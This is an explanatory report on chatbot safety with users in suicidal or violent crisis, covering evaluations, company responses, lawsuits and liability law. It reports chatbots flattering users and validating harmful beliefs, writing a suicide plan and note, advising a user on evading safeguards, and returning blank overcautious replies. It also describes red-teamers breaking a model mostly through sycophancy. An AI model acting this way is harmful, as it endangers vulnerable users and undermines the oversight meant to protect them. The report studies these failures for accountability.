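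| Appropriate replies | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversations of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Resumed conversations | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The resumed conversations are the closest to those in the lawsuits, where the chatbot had often been agreeing with the user for weeks. Opus 4.5's 91% is a good result, but the model did far worse in a similar Anthropic test on sycophancy. It took over older conversations that might have become sycophantic and corrected course only 10% of the time. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time, which Anthropic attributes to training that emphasised disagreement, sometimes more than users might find reasonable. Evidently, a model can learn to recover in conversations about suicide and still go along with a user's other mistaken beliefs.

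Newer versions have not always been better. Anthropic publishes a "system card", a report on its own tests, with each major model. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and said it had largely dealt with them by changing the system prompt on Claude.ai. That change protects only people who use Anthropic's own app. Anthropic also found that Opus 5's replies were sometimes too long and detailed when the aim was to reduce harm.

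Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports mixed results on harmful requests in general. The model gave undesirable replies to single requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and did about as well as its predecessor in conversations of several turns. The Claude.ai system prompt again improved both results.

OpenAI's 91% for the October 2025 version of GPT-5 is not comparable with Anthropic's 86% for Opus 4.5. OpenAI selected difficult conversations, Anthropic mixed different levels of urgency, and each company set its own standard for an acceptable reply. Developers' figures are useful for comparing one company's models over time, provided the test stays the same.

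### Simulated users in crisis

The study that best matches the known incidents is *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research group FAR.AI. A language model played six people, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The person was thinking about suicide in half of the conversations and planning it in the other half.

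Another model then checked each reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating harmful beliefs or taking the place of human contact. Claude Sonnet 5 produced five or more instances in 10% of conversations, GPT-5.5 in 17% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 36%. Replika did so in 77%, Grok 4.3 in 83%, and Character.AI in 85% to 93%, depending on the character. Character.AI's highest rate came from a character presented as a therapist.

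Claude did better than GPT-5.5, with 12 conversations against 20 out of 120 each, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Both models also produced at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of their conversations. When the simulated person moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23% to 10%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Claude fully recognised the danger in every conversation at the thinking stage but in only 77% at the planning stage.

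Chatbots could recognise a crisis and still give a harmful reply. Grok recognised the danger in 85% of conversations but had one of the highest rates of harm. The companion apps often responded without judgement, but they made crisis referrals far less often than the general assistants did (5.4% against 82.9%).

A chatbot can also avoid harm without helping much. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) measured helpfulness directly in *DistressBench*, which they wrote for Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and revised a checklist for each, with items such as naming a particular crisis service. A model's score is the share of the checklist that its final reply satisfies, with more weight on the important items.

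Of the 25 models tested, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first with 88.4%. OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 76.4%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6% and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 68.9%. Another Meta model, the older Llama 4 Maverick, scored lowest at 41.2%.

Muse Spark's lead may partly reflect the length of its replies. Its typical reply was 747 words, against 320 for the typical model, and longer replies have more chances to satisfy a checklist. It fell to seventh place after an adjustment for length, though the adjustment may be too harsh because a safety plan takes space. Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI in 2025 also raises the possibility of bias. A separate panel of judging models produced almost the same ranking, which makes biased grading less likely, but the test's design could still be biased.

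The typical model satisfied 94.5% of the items on avoiding harmful content, but only 46% of those on calming the situation. In 35% of the conversations where a model had fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified. However, Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations, and in 94.5% of them the model had still suggested some route to human help, though often a generic one.

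They also found a safeguard that seemed to trigger in the wrong conversations. Claude Fable 5 returned a blank reply in 7.5% of attempts. This happened in 34% of conversations with an escalating user, but in under 1% of those about planning suicide. The researchers could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model, and people using Claude's own app may never encounter it. A test that treated every refusal as safe would have given these blank replies the highest score.

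In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe another test, which they developed at Spring Health, a mental health company. Its 100 simulated users, ten of whom are not at risk, hold conversations of up to 30 turns and can leave when they get frustrated. Rein and colleagues report results for ten general-purpose models. The models were best at detecting risk, but none scored more than 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care. The two tests used different conversations and grading, so this weakness probably comes from the models rather than from the design of either test.

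None of these percentages estimates how often real users receive harmful replies. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) found that general-purpose models produced harmful content for 29% to 54% of test prompts on suicide and self-injury. It also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot, and found that failures were far rarer than in tests of the same product. The researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so they have an interest in that result. It is still plausible, because test designers look for difficult cases that most users never present.

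### Earlier tests

In August 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, published a much simpler comparison in the journal *Psychiatric Services*. Clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, and the researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions*, none of the three directly answered any question at the highest level of risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those at the lowest. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the three levels in between.

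Claude's odds of giving a direct answer were about twice ChatGPT's, while Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. If ChatGPT answered a question directly half the time, Claude would do so about 67% of the time and Gemini about 8%. A direct answer can be appropriate, such as when someone asks for suicide statistics or a helpline. Gemini was the least likely of the three to answer directly in this study, but less than a year later it was the most permissive in the McGill audit.

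Steel and colleagues also summarise a 2025 test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate used ChatGPT accounts registered to fictional 13-year-olds. ChatGPT gave one simulated teenager advice on self-harm within two minutes, and wrote a full suicide plan for one within 65 minutes. The test covered only ChatGPT, so it does not show whether another chatbot would have done better. In 2026 the Center used similar accounts to ask ten AI platforms for help planning violence, and eight regularly gave it.

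### Why the rankings disagree

Gemini's change of position has at least two possible explanations. RAND's researchers asked isolated questions, whereas McGill's attacking model had 20 turns to draw out a harmful reply, and Google had also released new models in the meantime. John Koetsier's *Fixing AI’s massive suicide problem*, a commentator's account of one company's test, reports a perfect score for a preview version of Gemini 3. The three findings could all be accurate, because the tests used different versions of Gemini under different conditions.

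The length of the conversation can greatly affect test results. Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 differed by at most two percentage points on single messages, but by 30 points over several turns.

Results can also depend on whether a test uses the chatbot's app or a programming interface. VERA-MH and *DistressBench* use programming interfaces, so they may underrate a company that puts most of its safeguards in the app. Tests of apps are difficult because the company can change the model without notice, even partway through a conversation.

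Language models do most of the grading, because human graders would be too slow and expensive for thousands of conversations. Researchers have checked some of these models more thoroughly than others. The Singapore study used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as its judge. Six experts reviewed the definitions it applied, but the reported agreement covers only those definitions, not its verdicts on conversations. GPT-5.4 gave Claude the best result, so simple favouritism toward OpenAI's own models cannot explain the ranking. Rein and colleagues compared their judges' verdicts with those of three clinicians. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' agreement with the clinicians was 0.73, and the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.64.

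In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Belli and colleagues had clinicians independently rate simulated conversations from an early version of VERA-MH. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the automated judge agreed with them at least as well. But all the clinicians worked for Spring Health, and people trained in one organisation may share assumptions that others would dispute.

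Good agreement with clinicians does not settle what a chatbot should do. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, a 2025 comparison of six models, found that only Claude and Grok 3 consistently invited the user to keep talking. Such an invitation might support someone until a human could take over, but it might also keep them with a chatbot when they should be calling for help. Graders would rank Claude and Grok 3 above or below the other four models on this point depending on which view they held.

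### Whether any developer is consistently better

Claude has the strongest record at avoiding harmful replies. In the two large 2026 tests of public products, its rate of serious failure was either the lowest or within one conversation of the lowest. Gemini's rate was about ten times Claude's in the McGill audit and three and a half times Claude's in the Singapore study. ChatGPT's rate was about six times Claude's in the McGill audit and less than twice Claude's in the Singapore study, where the difference could be due to chance.

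That advantage does not extend to giving help. In *DistressBench*, GPT-5.6 Terra beat every Claude model by at least four points, and Claude Sonnet 5, the safest model in the Singapore study, scored slightly below two of Google's models. The two results are compatible because a short, careful reply may contain nothing harmful and still leave out half of what a clinician would want.

Google's best result was behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's in all three tests, though only by a few points in *DistressBench*. Meta's results vary too much to judge the company as a whole. Grok and the companion apps did very badly in the Singapore study, but neither the McGill audit nor *DistressBench* included them. Koetsier also mentions low scores for Grok, but this is weak evidence.

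All of these tests are short compared with the use described in the lawsuits. Rein and colleagues collected 20 longer conversations, in which people tried for about 40 exchanges to make one of Google's smaller models misbehave. They succeeded in 18, most often by getting the model to be sycophantic. Because the conversations involved only one model, they can't be used to compare different companies' chatbots.

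### Requests to conceal a death

None of these tests measures how chatbots respond to someone who is hiding a death. The McGill audit's ten targets do not include it, the crisis tests concern people who may harm themselves, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's work on violence covers planning an attack. *The Telegraph* did receive advice on concealment from a Character.AI character, but only in a single staged conversation. There is therefore no comparative evidence that ChatGPT is more likely than Claude or Gemini to give such help, although both American murder cases involve ChatGPT.

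McGill's scoring would suit explicit requests for help with concealment, which a chatbot should refuse. It would work badly for messages like Darron Lee's, because a chatbot that refused to discuss an unconscious woman would get a perfect score. A checklist like the one in *DistressBench* would be more useful for such messages. It could give most of the weight to telling the user to call an ambulance, and separately record whether the chatbot helped make an explanation for the injuries more believable.

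## What companies say and change after a report

Test results go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their chatbots, often soon after an incident becomes public. The company tends to offer condolences and promise to look into the matter, then describe its existing safeguards and announce new ones. If someone sues, its lawyers usually deny responsibility.

### From condolences to court

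OpenAI's first statements are short and similar. When the Raines sued in August 2025, a spokesperson offered "our deepest sympathies", Fortune reported. That November, after seven more lawsuits, OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings, according to Fortune (2025). It used similar words about Sophie Rottenberg in August 2026, in an email to NPR quoted by Michigan Public. A company can reasonably decline to discuss the cause of a death on the day a complaint arrives. But OpenAI can find out what ChatGPT wrote more easily than anyone else, and it did not commit in any of these statements to publishing what it finds.

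In October 2024, Character.AI said it was heartbroken by the loss of a user, without naming Sewell Setzer, and published a list of safety measures at the same time. That November, Vidhay Reddy reported a message from Google's Gemini that said "Please die," a case that did not involve a death. Google called the reply nonsensical and said it had acted to prevent similar ones. It did not explain what had gone wrong or what it had changed, so outsiders could not tell whether the fix worked.

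On 26 August 2025, the day of the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI published a long description of ChatGPT's safeguards, including reminders to take a break and advice from more than 90 physicians. A year later its spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company trains ChatGPT to recognise warning signs, refuse harmful requests and suggest local crisis services. Such statements describe what the company intends and can be true even if the safeguards failed in a particular conversation. ChatGPT did refer Rottenberg to 988, but it also wrote her final note. Google's reply to the Gavalas lawsuit in March 2026, that Gemini had often referred him to a crisis line, could also be true even if Gemini's safeguards failed.

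The August post also promised parental controls, quicker access to emergency services and ways to involve a trusted person. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) previewed plans for the next 120 days and said the company would launch as many of the improvements as possible that year.

In its denial on 25 November, OpenAI repeated its sympathies and warned that its court filing contained "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". In the filing, OpenAI attributed any harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The claim of unforeseeable use fits poorly with the August post, because a company that trains its chatbot to answer suicidal users would expect to receive their messages. But lawyers often plead every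 available defence at this stage, so the list may not show which one OpenAI would rely on at trial.

Character.AI instead argued in January 2025 that free-speech protections covered its characters' words. Google, which Setzer's mother had also sued, said it had no part in designing or managing Character.AI's models.

In February 2026, OpenAI asked the public to "reserve judgment" on the lawsuits because early filings often leave out relevant circumstances. That is partly fair, but some of the missing evidence is in chat logs that OpenAI has tried to keep sealed.

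### What changed, and when

All the OpenAI changes below reached users after the Raine lawsuit, though the company says it had started work on some of them earlier.

| Date | Company | Change | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Character.AI | Parental controls | Setzer lawsuit, October 2024 |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls and alerts | Raine lawsuit, August 2025 |
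| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI | Sensitive chats go to a more cautious model | Raine lawsuit |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Expert council of eight members | Raine lawsuit, though recruitment began earlier |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s | Several lawsuits and a federal inquiry |
| By late 2025 | Anthropic | Self-harm classifier and crisis banner | No incident named by the company |
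| January 2026 | OpenAI | Age prediction | Raine lawsuit and a Senate hearing |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-4o removed from ChatGPT | Raine lawsuit and seven more |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Trusted Contact and safety summaries | Further lawsuits over suicides and shootings |

### Protections for teenagers

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that a parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts. The parent can then set quiet hours or turn off memory, and the teenager's account gets stricter content rules. If the system detects possible self-harm, a small team reviews the conversation and may alert the parent. If the teenager unlinks the accounts, the parent is notified.

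OpenAI admits that people can get around these protections. According to Consumer Reports, a teenager can easily do so by opening another account with a different email address or using ChatGPT without logging in. One critic told the magazine that the controls leave parents to manage a risk that the company should have designed out of the product. The controls also depend on parents knowing that there is a risk, and the Raines did not know what Adam was discussing with ChatGPT.

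Independent evidence on the alerts is limited, and one 2026 report found that they had failed. Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) tested them more systematically in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*. Trained testers held risky conversations from a child's account while watching the linked parent's inbox. The researchers counted the alerts, the harmful replies that got through and the harmless requests that ChatGPT blocked. This is the right way to test the whole product, but self-harm was not a separate category in the seven risk areas, so the study does not provide an alert rate specifically for suicidal messages. OpenAI has reported "encouraging engagement from families" without saying how many families use the controls.

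Age prediction is meant to cover teenagers whose parents never link an account. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signs such as the age of the account, the hours of use and the age the user gave. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage settings. Adults wrongly placed in those settings can confirm their age with a selfie through Persona, an outside company.

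The system mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that it had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million young people without the extra protections. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck with the teenage settings who saw the identity check as an invasion of privacy. If OpenAI applied those settings on weaker evidence that a user is under 18, it could catch more teenagers but would also restrict more adults.

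OpenAI also had a commercial reason to sort users by age, because it planned to offer erotic content to adults. In January 2026 all the members of its expert council opposed the plan, fearing that it would encourage emotional dependence and that minors would gain access. The company had already told them it would go ahead. In March it postponed the launch indefinitely, mainly to concentrate on other products, though it said internal concerns and technical problems were also reasons. The council's objection may have contributed to the delay, but the episode is weak evidence that the council can stop a launch.

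Character.AI went further than OpenAI. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November but keep the app's other creative features. It had already introduced parental controls that March, as Axios noted. The company cited news reports and regulators' questions among its reasons, so there is little doubt that outside pressure contributed. If the age checks work, removing the feature protects minors more dependably than trying to make every reply safe. The change doesn't protect adults, and Character.AI's characters were among the worst performers in the 2026 Singapore study.

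### Protections for everyone

OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In the company's tests, these models followed safety rules more consistently and were harder to manipulate. The switch can help only if the system detects that a conversation has become sensitive, and OpenAI gave no figure for how often it does. A gradual, philosophical exchange like the one Mathias Habib's family describes would be hard to identify as sensitive.

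Retiring GPT-4o had the most certain direct effect, since ChatGPT users can no longer receive its replies. OpenAI had first withdrawn the model in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. In its notice of the final retirement, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought GPT-4o back because some paying customers wanted more time to switch and preferred its manner. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that the company's stated reason for retiring it was low use, with only 0.1% of users choosing the model on a given day. That could still mean several hundred thousand people on a service with 900 million weekly users. Outside developers kept access for the time being.

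Trusted Contact extends alerts to cover adult users, but only if the user sets it up in advance and the nominated person accepts within a week. OpenAI says ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start talking to that person. Raila told NPR that there had been "good adoption" of the feature but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, called it a small step in the right direction. She pointed out that users can switch to another account, and that someone whose chosen contact declines may feel worse. She would prefer a trained person to join the conversation.

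It is hard to know whether the feature would have helped Rottenberg, who confided only in ChatGPT. Someone so determined to keep a secret might never nominate anyone. But a person might agree during a good week to an alert that they would refuse during a crisis.

Anthropic's helpline banner appears without any setup by the user, including for fictional scenarios centred on suicide. Its helplines come from ThroughLine, a service that covers more than 170 countries. Anthropic did not link the system to any incident or complaint about Claude when describing it, but publicity may still have influenced the company, because the lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI were already a warning to the whole industry. Anthropic published detailed results for its models' replies but not the classifier's error rate or the number of people who contacted a helpline after seeing the banner, so outsiders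 can't tell whether the banner leads anyone to get help.

### When companies alert families or the police

Unlike a banner, an alert takes the decision to seek help away from the user. OpenAI's rules for alerts depend on the user's age and on who is in danger. If an adult may attempt suicide, the company can notify a trusted contact if the user has named one. Otherwise it relies on ChatGPT to urge the user to seek help. For teenagers, reviewers can alert a linked parent. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) adds that the company may involve the police in a rare emergency if it cannot reach a parent. It also says that OpenAI puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom when these conflict. OpenAI was still working out how to contact the police when it launched parental controls two weeks later.

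Threats to other people come under a different policy, which allows referrals to the police. OpenAI says it first investigates the most worrying accounts more deeply, using structured criteria. There is good reason to treat these threats differently, because the intended victim has no say in the conversation, whereas an adult who writes about suicide has a strong claim to decide who hears about it. It is hard, though, to decide when violent writing amounts to a plan.

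### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, she had described scenarios involving gun violence. Human reviewers examined the account, and the company banned it. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the authorities, Fortune (2026) reports, but OpenAI decided not to.

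On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then took her own life. The next day, OpenAI met provincial officials at a meeting scheduled before the attack. According to SeekYourSounds, the province says the company did not mention the account at the meeting and asked for a police contact a day later. The people at the meeting may not have known about the account. OpenAI says it approached the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) on its own initiative.

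The fullest account of the decision comes from Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, who wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. O'Leary (2026) explained that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI then required before referring an account to the police. The company had since relaxed its criteria so that staff could contact the police even if a user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new rules.

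O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" earlier, so it probably began before the shooting. That supports OpenAI's claim that it was already improving its process. If the company could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned, it might have found this one in time. She does not mention such a review in her letter.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders did not detect. Staff found the account only after her name became public. O'Leary promised better detection, direct contacts with Canadian police and more local crisis resources.

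In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". The province sued OpenAI in September. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's allegation that OpenAI's reviewers recommended a referral to the police and its leadership refused. OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered calling the police, which is less than the province alleges (CP24, *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, 2026).

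The province also claims that one phone call could have prevented the attack. It might have, since the police would have had more than seven months to act. But they would have had to decide what the messages meant and whether they had legal grounds to intervene, and nobody can know what they would have found.

The plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's replies as well as OpenAI's silence. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) cites a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on getting past its safeguards. OpenAI responded to the lawsuits with a motion to dismiss, filed weeks before a less redacted version became public on 7 December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The company accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times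 and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

As in the Raine case, these totals don't show what ChatGPT said when it didn't refuse. They may even help the plaintiffs show that OpenAI had reason to worry, because 1,800 refusals mean that the safeguards kept catching unacceptable requests. OpenAI also says that after a series of more cautious replies, she complained about the new version, wrote that she would use another AI model, and cut her use of ChatGPT by over 90%. If so, the safeguards worked only in a narrow sense, because a person who takes a violent interest to another chatbot is no less dangerous, and OpenAI can no longer see the warning signs.

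OpenAI defends its decision not to call the police by arguing that it had no legal duty to do so. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes its argument that it lacks the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI has made a similar argument about the Florida State University shooting, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Altman's apology is consistent with this defence, since a company can regret a lawful decision, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the decision was a good one.

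### A stalking case in California

A woman who sued OpenAI anonymously in April 2026 alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions about her, produced false clinical reports that portrayed her as dangerous, and encouraged him to send death threats. He allegedly shared the reports with her family, friends and colleagues.

Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) gives the woman's version of how the safeguards worked. An automated system flagged the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated his account. The next day a human reviewer decided this was a mistake and restored the account, although the chat logs allegedly named people he was targeting. The woman says she later sent OpenAI a notice of abuse and that it took no action. Police arrested the man in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts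 over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and he left a mental health facility because of what the lawsuit calls a procedural failure by the state.

OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. The woman sued the next day. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs. This was an emergency order to reduce a possible danger, so the judge did not decide whether her allegations were true.

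OpenAI's date is hard to reconcile with her claim that she had already complained. Both could be accurate if her notice never reached anyone who understood it, but that would also be a failure. If the logs did name his targets, OpenAI would have known who was at risk, which would make the case closer to the psychotherapist's situation than Tumbler Ridge was. Locking an account stops one source of encouragement, but it does not warn the person in danger, and the man could have opened another account or used a different chatbot.

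The two cases also suggest that adding human reviewers may not solve the problem. In Tumbler Ridge, people reviewed the right account but applied a rule that was too narrow. In the stalking case, if the complaint is right, a person reversed a correct automated decision.

### The privacy objection

OpenAI has said it tries not to overuse police referrals, partly because officers at the door can distress a user who meant no harm. A mistaken alert to a parent can also do damage, since the teenager may be writing about abuse at home or something their parents would punish. OpenAI limits the information it sends, but even a notice without quotations reveals that the teenager has been in distress and was talking to a chatbot about it.

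Privacy is a weaker reason for withholding records after a death. Before suing OpenAI, British Columbia asked the company for Van Rootselaar's chat history, and OpenAI refused. OpenAI later asked the federal court to seal the passages quoted in the lawsuits, citing provincial privacy law, the police investigation and an American law on electronic communications. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the request, with narrow exceptions such as guidance on weapons. She noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that no person in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest.

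Eby has called for a national threshold for when AI companies report users. With a common rule, a few employees would not have to invent one, and users could know in advance when a company may report them. Someone would still have to judge whether a message is a threat or part of a story.

### Do the changes only follow publicity?

Critics say OpenAI acts when it is under pressure. Belanger (2025), in *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls*, described a series of announcements that began on the day of the Raine lawsuit. Engadget's *OpenAI is launching age prediction for ChatGPT accounts* noted that the company turned to automatic restrictions for minors only in the months after the lawsuit. OpenAI set out its age-prediction plans on 16 September 2025, the day Adam Raine's father testified to the Senate.

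An OpenAI post on violence from April 2026 drew similar criticism. Dupré, in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, reports that OpenAI published the post while journalists were asking it about seven new lawsuits from Tumbler Ridge families. The lawsuits became public the next day. The post did not mention Tumbler Ridge or any other attack, although Altman had apologised a few days earlier. Dupré objects that a reader could mistake the post for a plan to prevent harms that had not yet happened.

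OpenAI replies that the work was "already underway", and some evidence supports this. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published on 4 August, three weeks before the Raine lawsuit, the company said its goal was to help people use ChatGPT well, not to hold their attention. It had also begun assembling its expert council earlier that year. By then, however, journalists had been reporting on users' delusions for months, so even these steps came after some of the publicity.

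In its post of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it to speak sooner. This strongly suggests that publicity brought forward the announcement, and probably some of the changes too, although some of the work was already under way. A company may also first learn from a lawsuit that a conversation preceded a death, but that is a weaker excuse for acting late if its own classifiers had already flagged the user, as the Raines allege.

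The claim that safe changes take time is more convincing for some measures than for others. OpenAI suggested a trusted contact feature in August 2025 and launched it more than eight months later. The feature needed consent from two people, trained reviewers and wording that would not make a crisis worse, so the long preparation is understandable. The errors in age prediction also show the risk of releasing a complicated safeguard to millions of people before it is reliable.

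OpenAI needed no new technology to withdraw GPT-4o, which it had already withdrawn once and then restored. It still kept the model available for more than five months after the Raines sued, though it had begun to send some sensitive conversations to other models.

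## What courts, prosecutors and regulators have done

The plaintiffs suing OpenAI argue that choices like keeping GPT-4o available made the company legally responsible for its users' deaths. As of early December 2026, no reported judgment had held a chatbot's maker liable for a death. Judges had mostly ruled on narrower matters, such as which court should hear a case.

| Date | Court | What the judge decided | What remained open |
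|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Federal, Florida | Most of Megan Garcia's claims against Character.AI and Google could go ahead | Whether her allegations were true, and whether a chatbot's words are speech |
| February 2026 | State, San Francisco | One judge should handle twelve suits against OpenAI | All questions of liability |
| April 2026 | State, San Francisco | OpenAI had to keep an alleged stalker's account locked for the time being | Whether OpenAI had done anything wrong |
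| April 2026 | Federal, San Francisco | The Soelberg estate's suit did not have to wait for a related state case | All questions of liability |
| September 2026 | Federal, Florida | Florida's suit against OpenAI belonged in state court | Whether OpenAI deceived consumers |
| December 2026 | Federal, San Francisco | Most of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's quoted chats could become public | Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone |

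The May 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the most important for the law. Sewell Setzer's mother had sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google, and the defendants had asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. When considering such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy if they were. The ruling is therefore not evidence that the chatbot harmed Setzer. Other courts don't have to follow it, though lawyers on both sides of the OpenAI cases have good reason to study it.

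### Is a chatbot a product or a service?

Product liability law covers defective products and missing warnings. Under its strict form, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Someone who sues over a service usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the provider took less care than a reasonable one would have. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides from George Mason University, notes that some lawyers consider product liability "highly punitive", which helps explain why companies want to avoid it.

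OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Older cases give that position some support. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that readers who became gravely ill after relying on a mushroom guide could not sue its publisher under product liability, because that law covers a book as an object and not the ideas in it. A chatbot's bad advice seems closer to an error in a guidebook than to a defect in a physical object. But the same court suggested in passing that software might count as a product if it failed to produce the result its makers had designed it for.

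The families reply that they are suing over how ChatGPT works, not over its ideas. Their lawyers' petition, filed with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lists the features they consider defective: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, persistent efforts to prolong conversations, and constant availability that can take the place of other people.

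Conway made a similar distinction. She treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. Sycophancy is harder to classify because it comes from training but reaches the user only as words. If it counts as a design defect, families can challenge almost any harmful reply that flatters or agrees with the user. Otherwise, they are left with claims about age checks, memory and alerts, which are weaker in cases involving adults.

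Under California law, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to justify the design. OpenAI could point to the many people who use ChatGPT without harm, and the families could point to newer models that respond better.

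Whether a court treats a chatbot as a product or a service also affects what a jury may hear about such improvements. In California's state courts, plaintiffs cannot use a company's safety measures after an injury to prove negligence, but they can use them in a strict liability claim. Federal courts generally exclude such evidence in both kinds of claim. OpenAI's changes since the Raine lawsuit could therefore help a family suing in a California state court but be largely useless to one suing in federal court.

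### Are its replies protected speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech, including through damages awarded by a court. Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive its characters' words, regardless of who or what produced them. Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the output as speech. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* called this a "punt". In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal early, so no higher court considered the question.

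There is a serious argument for protecting chatbot answers as free speech. People ask chatbots about medicine, politics and religion, and without that protection a government could punish answers it disliked. Courts have also refused to hold artists liable for suicides. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who believed an Ozzy Osbourne song had led to their son's death.

Unlike a song, which addresses everyone who hears it, a chatbot may be replying to one person who has just disclosed a plan to die. American courts have sometimes punished people for what they wrote or said in that situation. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by phone and text message to end his life. In a 2014 case about a man who sought out suicidal people online, the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down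 the parts of a state law that banned encouraging or advising suicide, but upheld the ban on assisting it.

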